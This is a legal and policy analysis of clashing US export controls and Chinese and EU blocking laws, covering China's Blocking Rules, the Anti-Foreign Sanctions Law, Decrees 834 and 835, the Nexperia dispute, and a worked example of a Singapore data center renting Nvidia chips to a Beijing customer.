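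The Commission has held back from using the Statute. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called it a last resort in November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* that on December 4 the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, again gave no clear answer on whether the EU would use it. McGrath said there was still room for diplomacy.

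One of the American exemptions ends on April 7, 2027. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a listing, so the Commission would have to act by about February 7 for it to take effect in time, unless both agree early not to object. European governments have openly defended the court, but the Commission still hesitates to make companies choose between American and European law for the court's sake. It is even less likely to do so for Chinese customers of European data centers.

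## How does China forbid compliance with foreign controls?

China can order companies not to comply with a foreign law, much as the EU does. It can also punish companies for helping to carry out foreign measures that no order covers. It has built up these powers through five instruments since 2020. By early December 2026, it had forbidden compliance with American sanctions on five oil refineries and cooperation with two European investigations. It had threatened to retaliate over the American control on rented computing power, but had not announced a ban on complying with it.

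### The Unreliable Entity List

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) created the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), the ministry can list foreign companies that cut off Chinese companies or discriminate against them without a commercial reason, or that harm China's national interests. A listed company may be barred from trading with China, investing there or sending staff there. Unlike the American Entity List, which stops others from supplying the companies on it, the Chinese list mainly punishes companies for refusing to supply Chinese ones.

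### The 2021 Blocking Rules

China's first blocking statute, MOFCOM's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021), took effect on January 9, 2021. Usually called the Blocking Rules, it covers foreign laws that improperly restrict normal business between Chinese parties and a third country. American sanctions that stop a Chinese refinery from buying Iranian oil fit this description, but an American ban on shipping chips from California to Shanghai does not, because no third country is involved.

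A Chinese company affected by such a law must report it to MOFCOM within 30 days, the same period as under the EU Statute. A group of government departments led by MOFCOM then decides whether the foreign law is improper. If it is, MOFCOM can issue a blocking order that forbids people to recognize, carry out or comply with the law.

Companies can apply for an exemption, and MOFCOM has 30 days to decide after accepting the application. The European Commission has no such deadline. MOFCOM can warn or fine Chinese companies that disobey a blocking order, but the rules don't set an amount for the fine. Chinese companies can sue anyone who harms them by obeying the blocked law, unless that party has an exemption. They can also sue anyone who profits from a foreign judgment based on that law.

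If a company suffers heavy losses because it followed a blocking order, the Chinese government "may" give it necessary support, but the clause does not specify the amount or type. European reformers want a compensation fund for the same purpose.

### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law

The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法* (2021), the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, followed in June 2021. It lets officials draw up a countermeasure list of people and organizations that directly or indirectly take part in making, deciding on or carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against China. The penalties include entry bans, asset freezes and bans on doing business. Officials can extend them to a listed person's spouse and close relatives, to a listed organization's senior managers, and to other organizations that these people run or control.

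The Chinese State Council's 2025 provisions for implementing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (*实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*) specify that officials can freeze shares, intellectual property and unpaid invoices as well as cash. A foreign chip company with no factory in China could therefore still lose the use of its Chinese patents or the money its customers owe it.

The law also allows lawsuits without a blocking order. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that under Article 12, Chinese citizens and organizations can seek damages from anyone who harms them by carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure. In an early case, described in Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order*, a Chinese company sued a Swiss one in the Nanjing Maritime Court for withholding a payment because of American sanctions.

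### Decree 834 and supply chains

The State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees in the spring of 2026. Decree 834, dated March 31, concerns supply chains. According to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026), it lets the government investigate foreign entities that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies or substantially harm them through discriminatory measures. The government can then restrict those entities' trade and investment and suspend visas. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) interprets the decree as allowing retaliation against foreign export controls and against companies that reduce their dependence on China.

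The decree also penalizes people who violate Chinese law when gathering information about supply chains in China. This could affect an exporter that asks its Chinese distributor who the final customers are. American regulators expect exporters to ask this, but how an exporter collects the answers could be illegal in China.

### Decree 835, step by step

The State Council adopted Decree 835 on April 7, 2026 and published it on April 13. White & Case says the decree took effect on April 7, while *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026), a note from CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on export controls, gives April 13. The difference seems to have had no practical effect, since China first used the decree in May.

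Unlike the Blocking Rules, Decree 835 is not limited to foreign laws that interfere with trade with third countries. It could therefore cover the earlier example of a European server maker's Shanghai subsidiary that refuses to deliver H100 servers to a Chinese buyer because of American law. The text in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) and the summary by Reed Smith suggest that the case would go like this:

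1. The buyer proposes that the Ministry of Justice examine the American chip rule. The ministry works with other departments and can investigate or consult foreign governments. It applies the criteria discussed earlier, including whether the conduct has an appropriate nexus with the United States.
2. If the ministry finds the rule improper, it may announce this publicly. Nobody may then carry out the rule or help to do so. The subsidiary can ask for permission to comply because of special circumstances, but the decree sets no deadline for an answer.
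3. The buyer can sue the subsidiary, asking a court to order it to stop following the American rule and to pay compensation. China's State Council says that the authorities will guide and support such lawsuits.
4. Officials can summon the subsidiary's managers and tell them to correct its behavior. The Ministry of Justice can also issue a prohibition order addressed to the subsidiary itself.
5. If the subsidiary breaches that order, officials can fine it, exclude it from government contracts, and restrict its trade, its data transfers and its staff's travel. They can also prosecute if the conduct is a crime under another Chinese law.

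The term "prohibition order" has two meanings. Lawyers use it for a blocking order under the 2021 rules, which forbids everyone covered by those rules to comply with a foreign measure. Under Decree 835, the general ban comes with the announcement, and a prohibition order deals with what one organization or person is doing.

Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office argue in CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) that a company faces administrative penalties only if it continues after receiving a prohibition order, although a customer can sue before then. If officials follow this reading, the subsidiary would get a clear warning before the state punished it, but it might still have to pay the buyer for a refusal before the warning.

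The ban may also apply abroad. *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* (郑, 应 and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering people and organizations inside or outside China. A court in Beijing could rule against the European parent too, but any money it awarded would be hard to collect unless the parent had property in China.

### The Malicious Entity List

Decree 835 also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreign organizations and individuals that promote or take part in carrying out an improper foreign measure. The government can freeze their assets in China, deport their staff, fine them and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them or send them data.

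China can apply the same penalties to any organization that a listed party controls or has helped to establish or operate. The decree sets no minimum ownership. If a listed American company owned 30% of a joint venture in Shanghai and helped to run it, the venture could face these penalties, whereas a 30% stake would not be enough by itself under the suspended American Affiliates Rule.

The Global Law Office lawyers expect the list to be mainly for politicians, think tanks, scholars and political organizations, not ordinary companies. Officials may intend to use it that way, but Reed Smith's summary of the decree mentions no exclusion for companies. A cloud provider that lobbied for the American rule on remote access would be more exposed than one that obeyed it reluctantly, because its lobbying could count as having "promoted" the measure as well as carried it out.

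### The order on five refineries

On May 2, 2026, MOFCOM issued the first order under the Blocking Rules. It forbids recognizing or complying with American sanctions on Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian and four smaller companies. The United States accuses all five of buying Iranian oil. Its sanctions freeze any assets they have under American control and forbid transactions with them.

China chose the older Blocking Rules even though it already had Decree 835 by then. Debevoise, in *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), sees this as part of a measured approach, since the newer decree arguably reaches further abroad. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that Article 19 of Decree 835 leaves restrictions on Chinese trade with third countries to any other rules that already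 cover them, as the Blocking Rules do. The second explanation is stronger because it rests on the decree's text, though both could be true.

The order binds Chinese citizens and companies registered in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. Lawyers disagree about whether it also binds foreigners who live there. Debevoise says it does, while Squire Patton Boggs says an American executive of a Chinese subsidiary is exempt even though the subsidiary is not. The text supports Squire Patton Boggs's reading, at least on fines, because the penalty clause mentions only Chinese citizens, legal persons and other organizations. The clause on lawsuits has no such limit, so a foreign company that stops doing business with one of the refineries could still be sued for damages.

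Within days, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that anyone who complied with the Chinese order, including a foreign bank, could face sanctions and lose access to the American financial system, according to Squire Patton Boggs. A Chinese bank would risk its dollar business if it processed Hengli's payments, and a fine and a lawsuit in China if it refused because of the sanctions.

The American threat is much more serious for a large international bank, because it cannot easily do without dollars. But MOFCOM may also have had a political aim. Squire Patton Boggs suggests that the order could have been a bargaining chip for the upcoming summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to media reports cited by Morrison Foerster, Trump said after the summit that he was considering lifting the sanctions. This is weak evidence that the order worked, since the leaders had many other things to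 trade.

### Banks and chipmakers in Chinese courts

Chinese courts had begun to hear claims about compliance with American sanctions before MOFCOM issued the order. Morrison Foerster describes how Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader in July 2023. Two American banks handling the transfer never completed it. The US Treasury sanctioned the trader seven months later, and in May 2024 the banks told Haiyue that the money was frozen or had gone to the Treasury.

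Haiyue was not under sanctions itself. In February and March 2026 it sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the $40 million plus interest, relying on the principles behind the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and the Blocking Rules. Both courts had accepted the cases but not decided them when Morrison Foerster wrote. If Haiyue wins, a foreign bank's Chinese subsidiary could have to pay for a decision that another part of the group made in New York.

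In September 2025, the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, the Dutch chip subsidiary of the Chinese company Wingtech. A Dutch court then placed most of Wingtech's voting rights under an administrator. In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its senior executives. It wants about $1.2 billion in damages and an order making the defendants help end the Dutch measures or, failing that, hand over all of Nexperia's shares.

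Obeying such an order could put Nexperia's executives in breach of Dutch law. But the lawsuit shows only what a Chinese company is willing to claim. If a Chinese court grants the claim and finds assets to enforce it against, that will be better evidence of how far the Chinese law reaches.

### Decree 835 in use

China first used Decree 835 against an EU subsidy investigation, not sanctions. On May 15, 2026, the Ministry of Justice declared that the EU's investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, involved improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. The European Commission was examining whether Chinese subsidies gave the company an unfair advantage in Europe, and had reportedly demanded extensive information from Chinese banks. The ministry forbade anyone to help carry out the measures it had identified.

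Debevoise doubts that the ban would have much effect on people in Europe. If the Commission asks a company in Belgium for documents held in Belgium, the request might not count as extraterritorial under the decree's criteria. The ban matters much more to a bank in Beijing that holds the records.

The ministry used the decree again on August 19, in what CMS's *State Council Decree 835* calls China's second response to EU investigations of foreign subsidies. China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) identifies the company concerned as the online retailer JD.com, and reports that the US government counted only these two uses of the decree in an advisory of November 30. China used Decree 835 within about a month, after waiting more than five years to issue a blocking order under the 2021 rules.

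### The dispute over Huawei's Ascend chips

The conflict over AI chips began a year before the refinery order. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American law, then softened this to a warning that it could. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably needed an American license to have the chips made, because American software or equipment was involved, and had not obtained one. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly used the chips could then be violating the EAR too.

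MOFCOM replied on May 21 that anyone who carried out the American guidance, or helped to, could be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. On that reading, Huawei might have been able to sue a cloud company in Shenzhen if it had removed Ascend chips because of the guidance.

China's objection was unusually strong in this case because the United States was telling Chinese companies what they could do with Chinese chips in China. Even so, MOFCOM only issued a warning. It first used the Blocking Rules a year later, in the refinery order. The rules may not have covered the chip dispute anyway, at least where a Chinese company was using a Chinese chip in China.

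### The response to the remote-access rule

On November 17, 2026, the day after BIS announced its control on rented computing power, two Chinese ministries criticized it. MOFCOM said that China "will take countermeasures" if the United States insists on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

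Chinese lawyers use "long-arm jurisdiction" for the type of measure Decree 835 is meant to counter, but a spokesperson's use of the phrase has no legal effect. Only the Ministry of Justice can identify a measure under the decree, and only MOFCOM can issue a blocking order under the 2021 rules. A Chinese company that helps a foreign data center apply for an American license therefore does not yet breach either kind of ban.

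If China acts, it seems more likely to use the Blocking Rules. When a data center in Japan stops renting H100s to a company in Beijing because of the American rule, that rule interrupts business between China and a third country. MOFCOM also accused the United States of interfering in normal trade "between Chinese enterprises and those of other countries", which is close to the wording of the Blocking Rules.

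A blocking order would do little to help the Beijing company, however. MOFCOM cannot fine the Japanese operator, and a Chinese judgment against the operator would be of little use unless the operator had assets in China. Decree 835's ban is broader, but under Article 19 the older rules apply first in cases involving third countries.

The order could make things worse for Chinese customers. A data center that wants an American license has to find out who its customers are and who owns them. If Chinese law forbade the Beijing company to comply with the American rule, the company might need an exemption before it could answer the data center's questions. Without the answers, the data center would probably rent the chips to someone else. Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 would have a similar problem, because their American licenses require them to screen remote users.

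This gives the Chinese government a good reason to hold back, although it may also be waiting for the outcome of its trade talks with Washington. It has other ways to retaliate. On November 30 it announced export controls on legged robots, effective December 29, but little besides the timing suggests a link to the chip rule.

### Punishing those who help regulators

China has been more willing to punish individual companies for helping the American government. On August 5, 2026, it put Compliance Testing LLC, an American company, on its countermeasure list and forbade people in China to do business with it. According to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), MOFCOM said it did this because the company had supported actions against China by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator.

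On the same day as this decision, which was not about chip controls, MOFCOM listed six other American organizations over sanctions related to Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the United States alleges forced labor. One was Altana Technologies, whose software helps companies check their supply chains. The American rule on rented computing power will create a lot of similar checking work. A company that sells such checks could be an easier target for China than Nvidia, whose chips Chinese companies still want.

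Countermeasures are also easier to trade away than a general ban. In August 2025, China listed two Lithuanian banks in response to EU sanctions on two Chinese financial institutions. The EU announced on April 23, 2026 that it was lifting those sanctions, and China removed the Lithuanian banks from its list the next day. CTILS takes this as proof that countermeasures can make the other side reconsider. The timing suggests an exchange but does not show how much the pressure on two small banks influenced the EU.

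### The American advisory and China's reply

On November 30, 2026, the US State Department, Department of Homeland Security and Trade Representative issued an advisory warning American companies about six Chinese decrees from 2026, including Decrees 834 and 835. Companies, their employees and employees' families could face consequences such as prosecution, asset seizures and bans on leaving China, according to the advisory as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026).

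Two other decrees could make retaliation over chips more painful. *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) explains that Decree 842 lets Chinese companies challenge the legal protection of foreign chip designs. The state can also license a protected design without the owner's consent in a national emergency. Decree 841 lets border officials refuse entry to people under Chinese countersanctions, including employees of American companies.

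The advisory's account of Decree 834 is open to question. It warns that companies could be penalized for finding additional suppliers, but EconoTimes points out that the official text encourages companies to diversify their supply channels. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since China could welcome a factory that adds a second supplier but punish one that drops its Chinese supplier because of American policy. The decree's text alone does not settle how officials will treat a factory that drops its Chinese supplier for that reason.

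According to China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026), the advisory also says that American companies should not have to choose between obeying American law and protecting their staff and investments from Chinese retaliation. The complaint is reasonable, but European companies could have made it against the United States during the pipeline dispute, and Rubio's threat over the refinery order forced a similar choice on banks in China.

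MOFCOM rejected the advisory the next day. In Xinhua's *商务部：坚决反对美发布所谓中国“商业风险提示”* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson says that the Chinese measures are defensive, target no particular country and draw on other countries' laws, and that companies that obey Chinese law have nothing to fear. The spokesperson also lists the rule on remote computing power among China's grievances. To show that foreign business is doing well, the ministry cites a survey in which 92% of American companies reported profits in China. The survey is weak evidence about legal risk, because a profitable company can still have reason to worry about a lawsuit or an exit ban.

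### Defense or selective punishment?

The argument that China's rules are defensive has support. Haiyue lost the use of $40 million although nobody had sanctioned it. Huanqiu's *玉渊谭天:特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益*, a commentary in Chinese state media, argues that Chinese companies increasingly suffer from conflicts between other countries, such as the American pressure on Iran. Europe adopted its Blocking Statute for much the same reason, and China's Blocking Rules borrow from it. China has also used its general bans sparingly so far.

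The main criticism is that companies cannot tell in advance what these laws forbid. Unlike the EU Statute, Decree 835 has no list of blocked laws, and its criteria for an improper measure end with "other factors that should be considered". Reed Smith observes that this leaves officials wide discretion. They can also decide whether to announce a finding, summon a company or issue a prohibition order. Two companies that refuse the same customer for the same reason could therefore be treated very differently.

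The Global Law Office lawyers see this flexibility as an advantage because it lets officials avoid harming companies and the wider economy. That is probably true for a company China wants to keep, such as one that supplies parts nobody else makes. A company that China can replace has less protection, especially during a dispute with its home government. It may have little recourse if it is listed, because listing decisions under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law are final.

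China did not need these laws to punish foreign companies. In 2021 the Swedish clothing chain H&M disappeared from major Chinese shopping apps after an old statement about not buying cotton from Xinjiang resurfaced. Harris Sliwoski's *China's New Supply Chain Security Rules Raise the Risks for Foreign Companies* argues that the government can now use investigations and legal penalties where it previously relied on state media and commercial pressure. A formal process can be better for the company, because it identifies who made the decision and may offer an exemption. But it also adds penalties such as frozen assets and exit bans.

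American law has some of the same faults. BIS can also list companies that have broken no law. This weakens Washington's criticism of China, but it does not help companies that must deal with both governments. China could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of blocked laws, so that companies would know which foreign rules they could safely follow. Some officials may prefer the uncertainty, because a cautious company may avoid offending China even when no Chinese order applies.

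## What can a company do when two laws conflict?

A company facing conflicting American and Chinese laws has several legal options, but none works in every case, and most work better before China issues a prohibition order than after.

Suppose a data center operator in Singapore has Singaporean owners. Since early 2026 it has rented 1,000 Nvidia H100s to an AI company headquartered in Beijing, under a contract that runs until the end of 2028. The operator's subsidiary in Shanghai, which has 20 employees and $5 million in assets, found the customer and sends the invoices.

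### What each law requires today

The contract is above the American threshold, so the operator must have a license by February 17, 2027 to continue the service. It also needs a license for any new AI chips, whoever will use them, because Singapore is one of the five countries with their own license requirement.

Singapore does not enforce the American rule. It has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it expects companies to take them into account, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to help the United States check how companies use the chips.

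Singapore's contract law matters more to the operator, because the customer can sue if the operator cuts off its service. Singapore courts may excuse a company from a contract if carrying it out would be illegal in the place where it must be performed, but here that place is Singapore, where the service is legal.

China has not forbidden compliance with the American rule, but the customer could still sue the operator under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, or Chinese officials could investigate it under Decree 834 for interrupting normal business. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) ranks ending a Chinese contract to comply with foreign controls as the riskiest thing a company can do under these laws. The firm counts 67 additions to China's Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024.

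### If China issues a prohibition order

Suppose China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) forbids compliance with the American rule, as it did with the sanctions on the five refineries. The Shanghai subsidiary is a Chinese company, so it could no longer send the customer a termination letter that cites the rule. MOFCOM probably could not fine the Singapore parent, but the customer could sue the parent in China.

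Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a Singaporean bank refuses to honor a letter of credit involving Hengli. The firm warns that a Chinese court could enforce a judgment against a foreign company's assets in China. The operator's property in Singapore might also be at risk, because the Chinese and Singaporean supreme courts agreed on guidance in 2018 for enforcing each other's commercial money judgments. A Singapore court would first ask whether the Chinese court had jurisdiction over the operator.

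### Asking for permission

An American license is the best option, because it lets the operator keep its customer without breaking either country's law. Financial sanctions provide a precedent. Stephenson Harwood reports that a 2024 Chinese lawsuit against a European company over a suspended payment ended only after the US Treasury licensed the payment and the company made it.

But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides applications case by case, and it can refuse or attach conditions such as checks on the customer's users. If China had issued a prohibition order by then, that order might bar the customer from answering questions about its users. The Shanghai subsidiary might even breach the order by helping with the application, since the refinery order forbids "recognizing" the American measures as well as complying with them.

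A Chinese exemption may be unavailable to a foreign parent company. Debevoise reads Decree 835 as letting only Chinese citizens and organizations apply, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. The 2021 Blocking Rules have a similar limit. The Shanghai subsidiary could therefore get permission to comply, but its parent, which makes the decision and faces the lawsuit, could not apply.

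The subsidiary's duties would also continue during the review. Dacheng's *Navigating the Crossfire* (2026), by two lawyers in Beijing, notes that the Blocking Rules do not expressly suspend a company's obligations while its application is pending, although applying may help the company show good faith.

### Cutting or ending the service

The operator could take back 243 of the 1,000 H100s and leave the customer with 757. That would satisfy the American rule, provided that no other Chinese customers count toward the total. But the customer would lose almost a quarter of the capacity it contracted for, which is a breach unless the contract allows it. A prohibition order would forbid reducing the service because of the American rule, just as it would forbid ending it. The operator's suppliers might still object, since some reportedly refuse to supply cloud companies that have any Chinese customers.

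A company can lawfully end the contract for a real commercial reason. Dacheng distinguishes between applying foreign sanctions as company policy and being unable to perform because of an outside obstacle, such as a failed payment or the loss of insurance. The lawyers advise companies to keep evidence of the obstacle and of their efforts to get around it. Companies can then try defenses under Chinese contract law, such as impossibility or force majeure.

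The operator's obstacle might be that a manufacturer will no longer repair its servers. If the manufacturer stopped because of the American rule, a Chinese court would have to decide whether the operator was really unable to continue or was only obeying American law indirectly.

The timing could also count against the operator. If it dropped a reliably paying customer a week before the American deadline, a judge might infer the motive, as German courts have done since *Bank Melli*. Debevoise advises companies to revise termination clauses that refer expressly to foreign sanctions. This removes an obvious piece of evidence, but the operator's emails may still show why it ended the contract.

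### Separate companies and contract clauses

Setting up a company in Singapore to sign the contract would not help the customer, because the American rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Moving the contract to a sister company of the operator would not help either, because the rule also depends on the chips and who uses them. The operator could build a separate data center with Huawei's Ascend chips, but BIS has warned that using those chips may violate American law too.

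Separation is more useful against Chinese penalties. If the operator sold its Shanghai subsidiary, it would have no assets or staff in China for the authorities to reach. But it would lose its sales office there, and the sale would not cancel existing claims. Keeping the subsidiary and making every decision in Singapore gives less protection, because the subsidiary could still be sued. When American banks held up Haiyue's $40 million, Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries.

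A contract can settle in advance who bears the loss. Stephenson Harwood recommends a clause that lets a party suspend performance when there is a risk of sanctions, not only when performance would be illegal. The wording matters, as the Singapore case *Kuvera Resources v JPMorgan Chase Bank* (2023) shows. The bank refused to pay under a letter of credit because its internal records linked the ship to Syria. Its contract excused it from paying if the ship was subject to sanctions, but the Court of Appeal held that the bank had to prove that it was. The bank could not rely on its own assessment of the risk, so it was liable.

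A clause that satisfies a Singapore court may still fail in a Chinese one. Stephenson Harwood warns that Chinese courts may override a promise to follow American sanctions, and that an agreement to arbitrate may not prevent a lawsuit in China. The clause also would not bind BIS.

### Pleading Chinese law in an American case

American courts have two doctrines for defendants facing conflicting demands from two governments. Under foreign sovereign compulsion, a defendant is not liable for conduct that a foreign government forced on it within that government's territory. In a 1970 antitrust case, *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo*, a federal court excused oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner on the Venezuelan government's orders. The second doctrine, comity, is more flexible and allows a court to limit or dismiss a case out of respect for another country's laws and interests.

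The compulsion defense fits the operator badly. The operator provides the service in Singapore, and the Singapore government does not require it to. A Chinese prohibition order would also only forbid it to stop for one particular reason, not order it to continue in all circumstances. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), defendants accused of breaking the American embargo on Cuba cited Canadian and European blocking laws, but the court rejected the defense because those laws had not compelled them to sell to Cuba.

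Comity has helped some Chinese companies, but in private lawsuits. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, and the makers replied that Chinese law required it. The buyers won a judgment of about $147 million. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that judges should give respectful consideration to China's account of its own law but did not have to accept it. In 2021, an appeals court threw the case out on comity grounds.

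Comity is much harder to argue in export enforcement cases because the American government itself brings them. In its antitrust guidelines, the Justice Department maintains that it weighs foreign interests before it sues and that courts should not second-guess the result. It would probably argue the same about export controls. Under the Export Administration Regulations, obeying a foreign law also does not relieve anyone of the duty to obey the regulations.

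BIS can also punish the operator without a trial, by refusing it licenses for new chips or adding it to the Entity List. Congress has exempted most BIS decisions from the law that normally governs court review of government agencies. A Chinese order might persuade BIS to be lenient, but the operator could not count on it.

### The fight over Nexperia

The dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how quickly such conflicts can affect companies that have no part in them. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

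BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia was not on the list, so it could still buy American goods until the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiaries at the end of September 2025.

On September 30, 2025, the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia. The government cited serious failings in how the company was run and the risk to Europe's chip supply. At the request of Nexperia's European managers, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal then suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder, as a director. It also put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

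On October 4, MOFCOM banned exports of certain Nexperia products from China. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped production at a Mexican plant and cut output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the cost of the shortage at about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. Bosch, a car parts supplier, shortened working hours at several plants.

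Nexperia made the shortage worse in late October when it stopped sending wafers to its factory in Dongguan, saying local management had not paid for them. The Chinese unit had already told its staff they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands.

Relief came from talks between governments. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on October 30, China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused the American rule starting November 10. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, but the court's measures remained in place.

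### What caused the Nexperia crisis?

The immediate causes of the car chip shortage are well documented: China banned exports of Nexperia's chips, and the company then stopped supplying wafers. China imposed the ban in response to the Dutch intervention, for which China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) held the Netherlands responsible.

It is less clear whether American pressure caused the Dutch intervention. According to court papers, American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to get an exemption from the coming restrictions. The Dutch government denies that it acted at America's request. The papers are good evidence that the Dutch knew what American officials wanted, but they do not establish that the Dutch issued the order for that reason.

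The allegations against Zhang are also unsettled. The managers told the court that he had made Nexperia order up to $200 million of wafers from another company he owned, when it needed at most $80 million worth. Wingtech denies wrongdoing. In February 2026 the court found enough reason for concern to order an investigation, but did not find that the allegations were true. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Nexperia also accuses Wingtech and others of building a separate supply chain in China.

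### Where the Nexperia dispute stands

Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, and Nexperia's managers are now fighting in court in two countries. Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan. Zhang (2026) reports in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* that Wingtech accuses them of carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures", a phrase from the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Before any trial, the court froze about 2.14 billion yuan in assets of Nexperia and its sister company ITEC, along with stakes in Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

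In November, Nexperia brought its own claim for $2 billion in the Netherlands. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU.

On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw the claims it had filed in China in May and not to enforce a Chinese court order freezing assets. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

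The maximum Dutch penalty is about $330 million at Yicai Global's exchange rate, and the 2.14 billion yuan of assets in China is worth about $320 million. Wingtech could therefore lose about as much in the Netherlands as it could collect from those assets, though the frozen stakes in Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries may be worth much more.

Wingtech still owns Nexperia but does not control it. The court-appointed officials plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech claims they proposed separating the Chinese operations.

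### Refusing more than the law requires

Many companies avoid such conflicts by turning down business that is still legal, which lawyers call overcompliance. Some chip sellers, for example, reportedly shun any cloud company with Chinese customers. It is unclear how far this has gone. On November 27, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the government had not confirmed whether Nvidia had halted server shipments to the country, AsiaOne reports.

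Research on trade has found similar effects, including the New York Fed study of American suppliers discussed earlier. The economists Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz found that most of the Western exports to Russia lost after the 2014 sanctions were products outside Russia's retaliatory import ban. They also found evidence in French data that disrupted trade finance was a cause. This is consistent with banks withdrawing from legal as well as illegal trade, but exporters may also have left because they expected Russia's economy to shrink.

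Overcompliance can occur even where a government forbids it. Dacheng relays reports that major financial institutions became cautious about lending to the five Chinese refineries around the time of MOFCOM's order.

A company can have good reasons to refuse business that the law allows. Checking who owns a customer costs money and may not give a clear answer, while an unnecessary refusal mostly harms the customer.

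### Which law companies obey

When a company has to break one law, it usually breaks the one with the smaller penalty. Suppose BIS values the Singapore operator's 1,000 H100s at $25 million. A civil penalty of twice that would be $50 million, and losing access to new American chips might cost the operator another $200 million. If China can reach only the $5 million in Shanghai, the operator can work out how likely American punishment has to be before obeying the United States is cheaper:

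$5 million ÷ $250 million = 2%

Even if Chinese punishment is certain, a chance of American punishment above 2% is enough to make following American law the less costly choice. This comparison leaves out the profit from the contract and any damages a Singapore court might award, but those would have to be very large to change the decision.

The best evidence for this explanation is that European companies abandoned trade with Iran after 2018, even though the law in their own countries required them to ignore the American sanctions. The law firm Stephenson Harwood expects international banks to be more likely than other companies to follow American sanctions.

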